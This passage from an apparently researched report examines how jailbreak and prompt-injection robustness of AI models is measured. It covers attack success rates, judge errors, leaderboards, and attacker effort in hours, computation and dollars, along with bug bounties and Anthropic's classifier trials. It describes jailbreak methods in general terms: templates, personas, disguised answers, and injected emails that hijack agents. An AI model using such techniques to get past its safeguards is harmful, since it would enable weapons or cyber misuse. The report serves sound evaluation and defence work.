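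Most of Biroli's experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model, which users of a commercial service can't do. A smaller test that changed characters in the prompt instead gave a similar pattern. Biroli states that the theory doesn't cover attacks that improve step by step, so none of this work yet predicts what an adaptive attacker would achieve with a larger budget.

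### Errors by the judge

A human or, more often, another AI model has to judge thousands of answers, and it makes two kinds of mistake. It misses some harmful answers and marks some harmless ones as harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues give the resulting rate as

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

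In one example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels about 80% of the answers from each correctly. On the first system, it labels 76% of the successful attacks and 16% of the failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 46%. On the second, it labels 90% and 30% as successes, so the measured rate is 60%. A reader would conclude that the first system is safer, though the rates differ only because of the judge's mistakes.

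This can happen even if the testers use the same judge throughout. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two automatic judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that insert strings of nonsense may also confuse a model into rambling answers that a judge takes for harmful ones. With agents, a judge that reads only the final reply could miss what the model did earlier. In 29.5% of cases in Arena's test, the model had used a tool before it refused.

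Judge errors matter most when few attacks truly succeed, which is what developers hope for once defences are in place. If one attack in 1,000 truly works, and the judge recognises every success but wrongly flags 1% of failures, the measured rate is 1.1%, and about ten of every eleven recorded successes are mistakes. Experts can correct this by reading every apparent success, which is feasible when there are few. They also need to read a sample of the apparent failures to estimate how many successes the judge missed.

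More specific instructions can make the judge's task easier. In *FORTRESS* (Knight, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each of 500 adversarial prompts, and a panel of AI models answered them. The questions are about whether a response gives a malicious person something they couldn't easily get elsewhere, which is closer to uplift than a general question about whether the model complied.

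Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that two attack success rates can be compared when they estimate quantities worth comparing and both measurements are valid. They also accept red teaming that never produces a rate, since one working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists. A single tester can produce a meaningful ranking by using the same requests and the same number of attempts for every model, and by checking the judge's errors on each. Two developers' separate reports rarely meet those conditions, and readers often can't correct the comparison afterwards because few studies keep sufficiently detailed records.

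### Reading the public scoreboards

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a jailbreak seeking help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds in one attempt. Its test items include both single messages and longer conversations, and the company keeps them private so developers can't train on them. The table shows its results for three models released in November 2026, along with the ceiling the formula gives for 100 independent attempts.

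| Model | Chemical, one attempt | Chemical, ceiling after 100 | Biological, one attempt | Biological, ceiling after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 76% | 2.9% | 95% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 90% | 3.3% | 97% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 99.7% | 6.2% | 99.8% |

The single-attempt columns are useful for comparing models under one test, but much less so for estimating how often a determined attacker would succeed. In a single attempt, attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Neon about four times as often as against Astra on chemical weapons, and about twice as often on biological ones. After 100 attempts at each biological request, the success rate against Astra could be anywhere from 2.9% to 95%, and an adaptive attacker could exceed even the upper figure, though a developer might well close the account before the hundredth attempt.

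Gray Swan also ran a public contest in late November 2026, in which the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Participants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of them got past a model's safeguards. But only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants succeeded even once, and those who did averaged about 133 successes each. The 2.8% average is therefore a poor guide to how well most participants did. It far understates the success of the skilled minority, the group that safeguards against weapons misuse most need to stop.

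On December 1, 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched a Safety Index that combines five tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals. Including harmless requests prevents a model that refuses everything from ranking first. The choice of weight can decide the ranking. The original version of FORTRESS, which the index adapts as one of its five tests, gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a risk score of 14.1 out of 100 and an over-refusal score of 21.8, while OpenAI's o1 scored 21.7 and 5.2. In a weighted average of these two scores, Claude comes out ahead only if the risk score carries more than about 69% of the weight.

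The index also tests models under different conditions. Artificial Analysis tests commercial models through their developers' own services, but runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety classifiers. These conditions reflect what an attacker would face, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the classifiers off, but the results don't show whose refusal training is better. The index also measures resistance only to what Artificial Analysis calls "common adversarial techniques", though later versions are due to add harder ones. Experts wrote the original FORTRESS prompts, which are single messages, in March and April 2025 by probing the models of that time. Knight and colleagues warn that prompts chosen this way may be unfair to models similar to those probed, and they used models from several developers to limit the problem. Because 500 of the prompts are public, a newer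 model could also do well simply because its developer has seen them.

In version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark, a draft from before 2026, the industry consortium MLCommons instead measures how far a model's safety score falls when testers add jailbreaks to ordinary harmful prompts. The average fall across 39 text models was 19.81 points. The fall shows the effect of the jailbreaks, but it can be small even for a very unsafe model, because a model that already answers most harmful requests starts with a low score.

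The MLCommons judge marked 17.1% of unsafe answers as safe and 29.7% of safe answers as unsafe. If those error rates applied evenly, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to give one about 30% of the time. Using the same judge before and after the attack cancels part of the error but shrinks the measured difference, so a true fall of about 38 points would appear as a fall of 20. MLCommons considers the judge too error-prone for high-stakes decisions. It also published the results without naming the models, so nobody could use them to choose between products.

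### Prompt injection rates

With prompt injection, an attacker can put the same malicious text in front of thousands of AI agents. If the text hijacks 1% of them, an attacker who emails it to 10,000 agents takes over about 100 without retrying. The single-attempt success rate is the right measure for mass attacks like this. An attacker targeting one company can keep sending new versions, so the success rate over many attempts matters more in that case.

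Not all developers report both single-attempt and repeated-attempt success rates. In a comparison of documents available in spring 2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark, and after 1 and 200 attempts for coding and computer use. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score on known attacks for one type of connection to outside data. Google had published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. OpenAI's later card for GPT-6 Astra estimated an 8.5% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The corresponding single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 0.6%, if all the attacks were equally likely to work, to 8.5%, if the same few worked every time, so the estimate can't be compared directly with another developer's single-attempt rate.

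Contests test models in a common setting against attacks that people invent on the spot. CAISI values them for this reason as a way to see how systems hold up under adversarial pressure. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), a team from Gray Swan, three AI developers and the US and UK governments' testing bodies, analysed a large public contest in hijacking AI agents. Its 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 worked. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models.

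Models that resist most attempts often still fail eventually. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, described an earlier Gray Swan contest in which participants got an agent to break its rules in about one of every 25 chats, and ultimately broke every agent they tested. Between 15% and 50% of the attacks that worked on one model also worked on others. An attacker can therefore test attacks on a model that nobody is monitoring and use only the successful ones on the real target, whose developer would see very few attempts before one worked.

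## Measuring how much effort a jailbreak takes

An attack success rate doesn't measure attacker effort, meaning the hours, queries or dollars needed to find a working jailbreak. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks two models for a defamatory article about a public figure. One model writes it immediately, while the other refuses nine times and complies on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts would report a 100% success rate for both models, but a measure of attacker effort would distinguish them.

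Computer security has a much older measure of this kind, the work factor, which is the amount of computation an adversary needs to break a system. Anyone can break a cipher by trying every possible key. With a 40-bit key, a machine that tests a billion keys a second finishes in about 18 minutes. With a 128-bit key, it would need around 10^22 years. Cryptographers are content if breaking the cipher takes more computation than any real adversary can manage, and Ehghaghi and colleagues think AI developers should have the same goal. But a language model has no key length from which to calculate the effort a jailbreak takes, so the only way to estimate that effort is to try to find one.

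### How smart cards and safes get their grades

Testers of smart cards and safes can't calculate how much effort an attack takes either, so they attack the product under fixed rules and grade the effort it took. Under the evaluation manual for the Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of IT products, evaluators score each successful attack by adding up points for five factors.

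| Factor | Fewest points | Most points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day | 19 for more than six months |
| Expertise | 0 for a layman | 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information | 11 for closely guarded secrets |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access | 10 for access that is difficult to get |
| Equipment | 0 for standard equipment | 9 for several custom-made tools |

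An attack that scores 0–9 points in total can be carried out by an attacker with only "Basic" potential. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and Beyond High (25 or more). The product's grade depends on the lowest-scoring successful attack. If that attack scores 9 or less, the product gets no rating, and the top grade requires a score of at least 25.

The seven-hour jailbreak that Davies described would score 6 points on this scale, all for the attacker's expertise, if the expert used public information, a normal computer and an ordinary account. That is too few for the model to get a rating. If the attack also needed information that the developer shares with only a few testers, this "sensitive" knowledge would add 7 points, and the total of 13 would earn the lowest grade. Making the expert work for a month instead of a day would add only 4. An evaluator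 might also add a few points for opportunity if the developer closes suspicious accounts quickly.

Burglary ratings for safes are simpler than measures of jailbreak effort. In the system run by UL, an American testing company, a safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack with common hand and power tools, and one rated TRTL-30 has withstood 30 minutes with cutting torches as well. Only the time when tools are working on the safe counts. Buyers can compare the minutes with the time their guards need to arrive, because the rating also specifies the testers' tools. Jailbreak testing does not yet have an agreed standard for the tools or the tester.

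### Expert hours at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) measures effort by how long the institute's experts took to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, whose team did the testing, gave more of these times in his talk.

| Comparison | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
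| Recent models from different developers | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other harmful requests compared with biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |

AISI found about a 40-fold difference in jailbreak times between the two models released six months apart. The UK government's announcement of the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes "huge strides" in safeguards. The comparison is weaker evidence of progress than it looks, because AISI names neither model and recent models from different developers differed about tenfold, so part of the gap may reflect who made them. The two times also cover different work, since only the seven hours included inventing a new attack.

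A single model can be harder to jailbreak on some subjects than on others because developers have spent more on protecting those subjects. Some classifiers screen only for biological misuse, and a strict safeguard on biology would disrupt fewer harmless uses than one on many other subjects. Davies thinks this explains why a model can look robust in its system card while people online post its toxic answers within days. The system card and the posts can both be accurate because they concern different requests.

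More capable models don't seem to be much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared models' scores on a difficult science test with their resistance to attacks from a public contest, and capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies and AISI both attribute longer jailbreak times mainly to deliberate investment in defences. On that view, a developer can't expect its next model to be more robust just because it is more capable.

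The experts behind these times look for new attacks full-time. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop an attack like the seven-hour one. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric". One expert's time doesn't show how much another's would differ, and the same team gets faster as it builds up a stock of attacks. So if the team needs seven hours for one model and seven hours for another a year later, the later model is probably more robust.

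OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of its tests of the model's safeguards, often within hours. Some of these jailbreaks got the model to carry out long tasks, such as developing exploits, apparently with no loss of ability. The testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, so an outsider would probably have needed longer. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks before launch, but UK AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the later GPT-6 Astra describes that model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't estimate how many hours or dollars a jailbreak would take.

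### Counting computing power

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure effort in computation, which depends less on who the attacker is. They count floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. Running text through a model takes about 2 × N × L operations, where N is the number of parameters and L is the length of the text in tokens (word fragments). A 250-token answer from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 trillion operations. The total for an attack also includes the computation used by any model that writes the attacker's prompts and by the judge that checks the answers. The researchers then find how much computation per request an attack has used, on average, by the time it has succeeded on half of the requests in a test.

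The researchers tried three kinds of attack on ten small open models, with up to ten steps per request. The first, which takes the least computation, puts the request into ready-made templates. The second uses another language model to rewrite the prompt after each failure. The third, which takes the most computation, uses the target model's internal workings to choose changes to the prompt, and tests 128 candidates at every step. On the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, templates needed 22.8 trillion operations to succeed on half of the requests, rewriting needed 38.9 trillion, and the internal method needed 399.7 trillion. After ten steps, the internal method had succeeded on 73% of requests, compared with 94% for templates and 97% for rewriting.

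The results show differences that success rates alone would miss. Templates succeeded on 99% of requests to the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 94% of those to the 7-billion-parameter one, but succeeding on half of the requests took almost three times as much computation on the larger model. Some of that extra computation is due to size rather than resistance, because the larger model has 14 times as many parameters and each of its answers takes about 14 times as much arithmetic even if it refuses no more often. Size also explains much of the 20-fold increase under the internal method. Attackers using a commercial service pay by the token, so their bills may not rise in the same way.

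Comparing versions of the same size avoids that problem. The makers of Tulu 3, an open model, released the version from each stage of its training. Template attacks needed 52.4 trillion operations against the version trained on example answers, but only 25.7 trillion against the final version, which had gone through two more stages. Developers normally deploy the final version, which in this case was the easier target. Extra safety training made another small model, Qwen3-4B, more robust to some attacks and less robust to another. Template and rewriting attacks then needed more operations, but the internal method, which had never succeeded on half of the requests against the original, did so against the safety-trained version after 189 trillion operations.

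These models had no classifiers around them, and no one was closing attackers' accounts. Measuring effort by computation also leaves out the attacker's own time. A specialist who spends a week thinking up a prompt and then types it by hand uses almost no computation.

### What FAR.AI paid for a jailbreak

FAR.AI measures effort in dollars. In July 2026 it launched a public leaderboard showing how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak with its tools. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), collects 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. They include 23 ways to frame a harmful request, 21 additions such as a fictional persona, 17 ways to disguise the content and 6 follow-up messages, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 combinations at random,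 and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by hand.

The researchers tested the combinations on 360 harmful requests, which they call attacker goals, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were detailed technical requests that outside specialists had reviewed, and half were more general but plainly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on 8 requests in a domain and dropped it unless it worked on at least 4. Combinations that passed then had to work on half of another 24. The researchers tested any that remained on all 72 and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three-quarters of them.

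| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 chosen by the expert | Average cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 if one exists |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's choices were universal in at least one domain, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Someone with the expert's experience would need an average of one or two tries on Grok and about two on Gemini. The expert hadn't tailored the set to any model, so a specialist who did might do better. Both searches had most success in the same places. Timm and colleagues think this suggests that expertise mainly improved attacks on weaknesses that a random search also finds.

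Neither search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's announcement, says that a $58 attack on Grok worked in "every domain we tested", but the full report contradicts this. The expert's set included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the previous version, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 eliminated all of those but had at least as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains.

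The $58 and $278 are averages, which FAR.AI calculated by dividing what it spent on a model by the number of jailbreaks it found. The whole random search on Grok cost roughly $3,700. The $14,000 is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the rule of three implies that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would, so an attacker should expect to try more than 300 before finding one that does. FAR.AI estimates that this would cost at least $14,200. It gives the same figure for Fable 5 and Sol in every domain, and for biology on Grok and Gemini, so the bound can't be used to tell which of them is strongest. A longer search that also found nothing would have raised the bound without any change to the models.

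Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would pay who stops at the first jailbreak. The cost is roughly

price per attempt × combinations tried before one works × attempts per combination

The number of attempts per combination depends on how the attacker tests. Timm and colleagues calculate that an attacker needs 103 attempts to be reasonably confident that a combination works on at least three-quarters of requests. The attacker can avoid most of these attempts by first trying each combination on 8 requests and continuing only with those that work on at least half. In a hypothetical case where one combination in ten passes this first test, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95, or 17.5 attempts per combination instead of 103.

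With this shortcut, a first jailbreak in the domains other than biology would cost an estimated $102–206 on Grok and $307–581 on Gemini. Without it, the attacker would pay roughly five to eleven times as much. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the dollar amounts. When the researchers varied their other assumptions, the amounts changed, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

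FAR.AI probably undercounted the jailbreaks. In a sample that its red-teamers reviewed by hand, its automated judges missed about 24% of the successful answers and wrongly counted only 2.3% of the failures as successes. But nobody checked whether the answers were correct, so some of the jailbreaks may have produced detailed but useless instructions.

### The Minimal Standard

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of the listed techniques can reliably get it to give practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Of the four models in the table, Fable 5 and Sol withstood everything in the test, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not.

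FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because passing it proves much less than failing it. The test leaves out many attacks, including all those that adapt to the model's responses, so a model that passes may still be easy for a better attacker to break. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers already stop in the products they sell, using methods they have described publicly, so its developer can't argue that the problem is unsolved. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models need closer testing.

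Timm and colleagues chose a minimum standard partly because it is much easier to define than a sufficient one, which would require detailed modelling of the risks. This makes the standard practical, but because it is based on common industry practice, it would be weak if every developer had weak safeguards, however dangerous the models were. FAR.AI plans to raise the minimum as attacks and defences improve. The report also labels safeguards "strong" when a jailbreak costs more than $5,000, an amount that a well-funded criminal group could easily pay.

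### Whose effort the figures measure

FAR.AI's prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They include the charge for using the model, but not the work of building the tools, the attacker's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. Timm and colleagues accept that, for anyone without the tools, the prices show which models are harder to break but not how much breaking them would cost. An attacker with better methods might pay less than the prices on the leaderboard.

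GPT-5.6 Sol shows how large the difference can be. FAR.AI tested it in the week of July 13, 2026, days after OpenAI reported that UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 within hours. Even at a hypothetical rate of $500 an hour, eight hours of an expert's time would cost $4,000, well under FAR.AI's bound of $14,200. The two results are compatible because UK AISI's experts could adapt their attacks and see inside the safeguards, and OpenAI had since blocked the jailbreaks they reported. But a decision-maker who saw only the leaderboard would think Sol was more expensive to break than it had been for a skilled team with good access.

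Automation reduces what an attacker must spend on expertise. In February 2026 UK AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. FAR.AI left it out, along with other methods that search by repeatedly querying the target, because running them for every combination and request would have cost too much. An attacker needs only one jailbreak and so doesn't have to run all those searches. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, to which the leaderboard gives its highest prices.

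Developers can automate the search too. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost more than $700,000 at an assumed dollar an hour. The best jailbreak it found let an attacker solve 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks before OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and none afterwards. OpenAI spent far more than FAR.AI did, yet UK AISI still found working jailbreaks by other means. The amount spent on an unsuccessful search is therefore a poor estimate of what a different kind of attacker would need.

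All these figures measure the effort of the first person to find a jailbreak. Once that person shares it, the next person only needs to copy it. UK AISI's times of 10 minutes with a public attack and over seven hours with a new one give a rough idea of how much time this saves. For this reason, smart card evaluators score the discovery of an attack separately from its later use. For a jailbreak posted online, the score for later use would be close to zero until the developer blocked it.

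Attackers can also switch models. If several models could give the same dangerous help, attackers only need to pay to jailbreak the cheapest one, so a developer that doubles the cost of jailbreaking its own model may only send them to a competitor. However, a cheap jailbreak is worth less to attackers if the model is less capable, and FAR.AI's prices don't account for that.

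## Bug bounties and what an unclaimed prize shows

A bug bounty is an offer of money to outsiders who find and report a flaw. Software companies have used bounties for decades, and AI developers now offer them for jailbreaks. A bounty can also measure attacker effort. If a developer offers $25,000 for a jailbreak and nobody claims it, that suggests finding one would cost more than $25,000, but only for people who were allowed to compete and thought the prize worth their time. A determined attacker may not be one of them.

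Jailbreak bounties are recent. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (August 2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's output. Anthropic was launching a programme with prizes of up to $15,000, though it said in its announcement that it already ran an invitation-only one.

### How a jailbreak bounty works

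A would-be bounty hunter normally applies to the developer, which vets them, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement and gives them access to the model with its safeguards on. The hunter gets a list of forbidden questions and looks for a universal jailbreak that makes the model answer all of them. The developer grades the answers, pays for those that pass and tries to block the technique.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for one prompt that would make the model answer five biosafety questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. The first person to succeed would earn $25,000, and OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial success. A nondisclosure agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message.

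These rules exclude some jailbreaks that an attacker could use, because an attacker doesn't need the same prompt to work every time. In its first biology round, OpenAI (2025) offered a separate $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several prompts. OpenAI (2025) repeated that offer for GPT-5 a month later, but the GPT-5.5 terms had no such prize. Adding questions also makes the main prize harder to win. A technique that works on any given question 90% of the time would answer all five about 59% of the time and all ten about 35% of the time, if the questions are independent. A hunter could easily miss the main prize with a technique that would give an attacker most of what they wanted.

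A winning technique may also be less useful than it looks. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how two jailbreaks of Anthropic's older safeguards affected the model's ability. Both scattered the request across harmless text and had the model disguise its answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right, but only 32.3% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. Someone who couldn't check the answers would take a considerable risk by following them.

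### What the price of a flaw measures

The idea of using bounties as a measurement comes from the computer scientist Stuart Schechter, who proposed in 2002 that the market price of a new flaw could measure a system's strength. A developer would offer a reward and raise it until somebody reported a flaw. The final reward would roughly equal the cost to the cheapest capable tester of finding one, and buyers could compare products by these prices.

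Andy Ozment argued in *Bug Auctions* (2004) that Schechter's market is an auction, and used auction theory to improve its design. A tester who has already found a flaw may keep quiet while the reward rises, so the final price depends on both how hard the flaw was to find and how many rivals the tester expects. Rainer Böhme (2006) compared bounties with other markets, such as insurance and contracts that pay out when a flaw comes to light. One of his criteria was how much their prices reveal about security. Karthik Kannan and Rahul Telang, in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities? Think Again* (2005), questioned whether private trade in flaws is good for the public. In their model, a company that buys flaws and warns only its clients almost always serves the public worse than a public body that takes free reports and warns everyone, because the company gains from leaking what it knows.

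Today's jailbreak bounties are cruder than Schechter's market because the prize is fixed and the developer chooses who may compete. A hunter who thinks they have a 20% chance of winning $25,000 can expect $5,000 on average, so if their time is worth $100 an hour, they should stop at 50 hours. An attacker with the same skill and odds, for whom a working jailbreak is worth $1 million, could justify 2,000 hours.

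In practice, a hunter can decide hour by hour whether to continue. If the hunter's time is worth $100 an hour, another hour is worth working only if it has more than a 0.4% chance of winning the $25,000 prize. At exactly 0.4% an hour, a jailbreak would take 250 hours on average and cost $25,000 in time, and in that sense Schechter's measure works. With a $50,000 prize, the hunter would continue until the chance fell below 0.2%, and the attacker with $1 million at stake would continue until it fell below 0.01%. So even under ideal conditions, an unclaimed $25,000 prize shows only that the hunters who could have claimed it thought the next hour had less than a 0.4% chance of success.

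An unclaimed prize is usually imperfect evidence of how hard a model is to jailbreak. Hunters who would need weeks to learn a new system may not start if someone else could win first. Some people work for reputation or curiosity and continue long after the money stops justifying the effort. Others could sell a jailbreak on a black market, leaving the prize unclaimed even though the jailbreak exists. Anthropic has acknowledged that risk and, alongside its bounty, pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

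### The trials of Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented bounties tested Constitutional Classifiers, the input and output classifiers that Anthropic trains on AI-written examples. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and block. Anthropic first tried them in a private bounty, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail.

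Anthropic received 800 applications and used Claude 3 Opus to grade applicants on effort, skill and ethics. It invited 405 people, of whom 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many they got answered. An answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of expected details. For most of the programme, participants learned which of their answers had passed and could then resubmit once.

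Sharma and colleagues estimate that the hunters worked about 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based the estimate on usage logs, calibrated against self-reported hours, which participants may have exaggerated. The hunters submitted 113 reports, and none contained answers to all ten questions, even with half the detail an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. No report contained more than five answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

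Anthropic paid out $95,000 in total, or about $20 per hour worked. At the hypothetical hunter's rate of $100 an hour, the same hours would have cost $472,000. Either these hunters valued their time at much less than that rate, or they had other reasons to take part, so nobody can infer the cost of a jailbreak from the size of the prize.

The result also applies to a prototype that Anthropic couldn't have sold, because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. One report did appear to contain a universal jailbreak. A software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier flagged an answer, and Sharma and colleagues didn't count the report because the classifier had worked. Excluding it is fair as a test of the classifier, but an attacker would still have had the answers. But most of the high-scoring reports scored well because of vague rewording or length, so the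 partial successes probably look more dangerous than they were.

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, objected to the goal of finding a universal jailbreak, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some of the questions would still show worrying gaps. The programme did pay for partial success, but Anthropic's later campaigns raised the reward for universal jailbreaks and cut it for narrower ones.

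Anthropic then built a more practical version of the classifiers, which increased refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. At first the company tested it only with automated attacks, in which 86% of 10,000 jailbreak prompts worked on the model without classifiers and 4.4% worked with them. From February 3 to 10, 2025, Anthropic let the public try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons in an online demonstration.

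Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 participants in a demonstration of the defence spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. On the third day, the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days. Over the last two, four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak and another with a technique that Anthropic judged borderline. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. If the demonstration had ended on the fifth day, the company could have reported thousands of hours without a universal jailbreak, as it had after the private trial.

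Anthropic notes that the demonstration was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in the laboratory. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it would normally respond to repeated attacks.

### The "++" version

Cunningham and colleagues report bounties on four successive systems. They define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives, and a universal jailbreak as one that gets answers to all eight.

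| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found by the bounty | Computing cost of the classifiers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
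| Final "++" system | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system first screens traffic with a probe that uses little compute, as Fable 5.1's safeguards do. This almost certainly reduces compute by a large amount. Bug hunters attacked the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, with up to $35,000 on offer, and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

The gain in robustness is less certain. Cunningham and colleagues call the final system the most robust of the four because it had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt. But that rate is based on one vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. If the final system had been as weak as the two-stage one, and attempts were independent, the chance of finding at most one vulnerability in that many attempts would have been about 48%. If it had been as weak as the last generation, the chance would have been about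 12%. Anthropic also changed the reward structure and half of the questions between the second system and the third.

A footnote in the same paper gives the clearest evidence that a prize can go unclaimed even when a system has universal jailbreaks. Experts working outside the bounty found some in the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had made 569,000 attempts on that system without finding any.

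When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that an outside bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, but that UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing. A well-funded attacker might match UK AISI's time and skill, though not its access to the safeguards.

### Contests that always pay somebody

Gray Swan's public contests reward the participants who do best, so the prize money is claimed however strong the models are. The contests still produce many working attacks. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a Gray Swan contest in spring 2025 that offered $171,800 in prizes for attacks on 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules, which works out to less than $3 of prize money per success.

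The later agent-hijacking contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed had a similar success rate, with an average of about 19 successful attacks per participant. These figures don't show the cost of a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, because most of the successes were single violations and many resembled one another. Such contests do give developers many attacks to train against, which a bounty that nobody wins may not.

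### Who pays for what

The programmes that existed in mid-2026 differ widely in scope.

| Programme | What it covers | Top prize for a jailbreak | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, weapons | Universal jailbreaks | $35,000 in the "++" trial | Invitation and NDA |
| Anthropic, hacking | Jailbreaks of Fable 5 | None | Open to anyone, no NDA |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 | $50,000 | Private, with an NDA in earlier rounds |
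| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaked company information, evasion of account limits | Jailbreaks excluded | Open to applicants |
| Google | Conventional security flaws | Jailbreaks excluded | Feedback buttons and a legal form for harmful answers |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks of any model on its list | Depends on severity | Must score at least 70% on one model |

Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a maximum prize of $25,000, up from $15,000, and Anthropic later raised it to $35,000. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) doubled its biology prize and made the programme permanent. By the earlier arithmetic, that doubling lets a hunter with a 20% chance of winning justify 100 hours of work instead of 50, which is still only two and a half working weeks.

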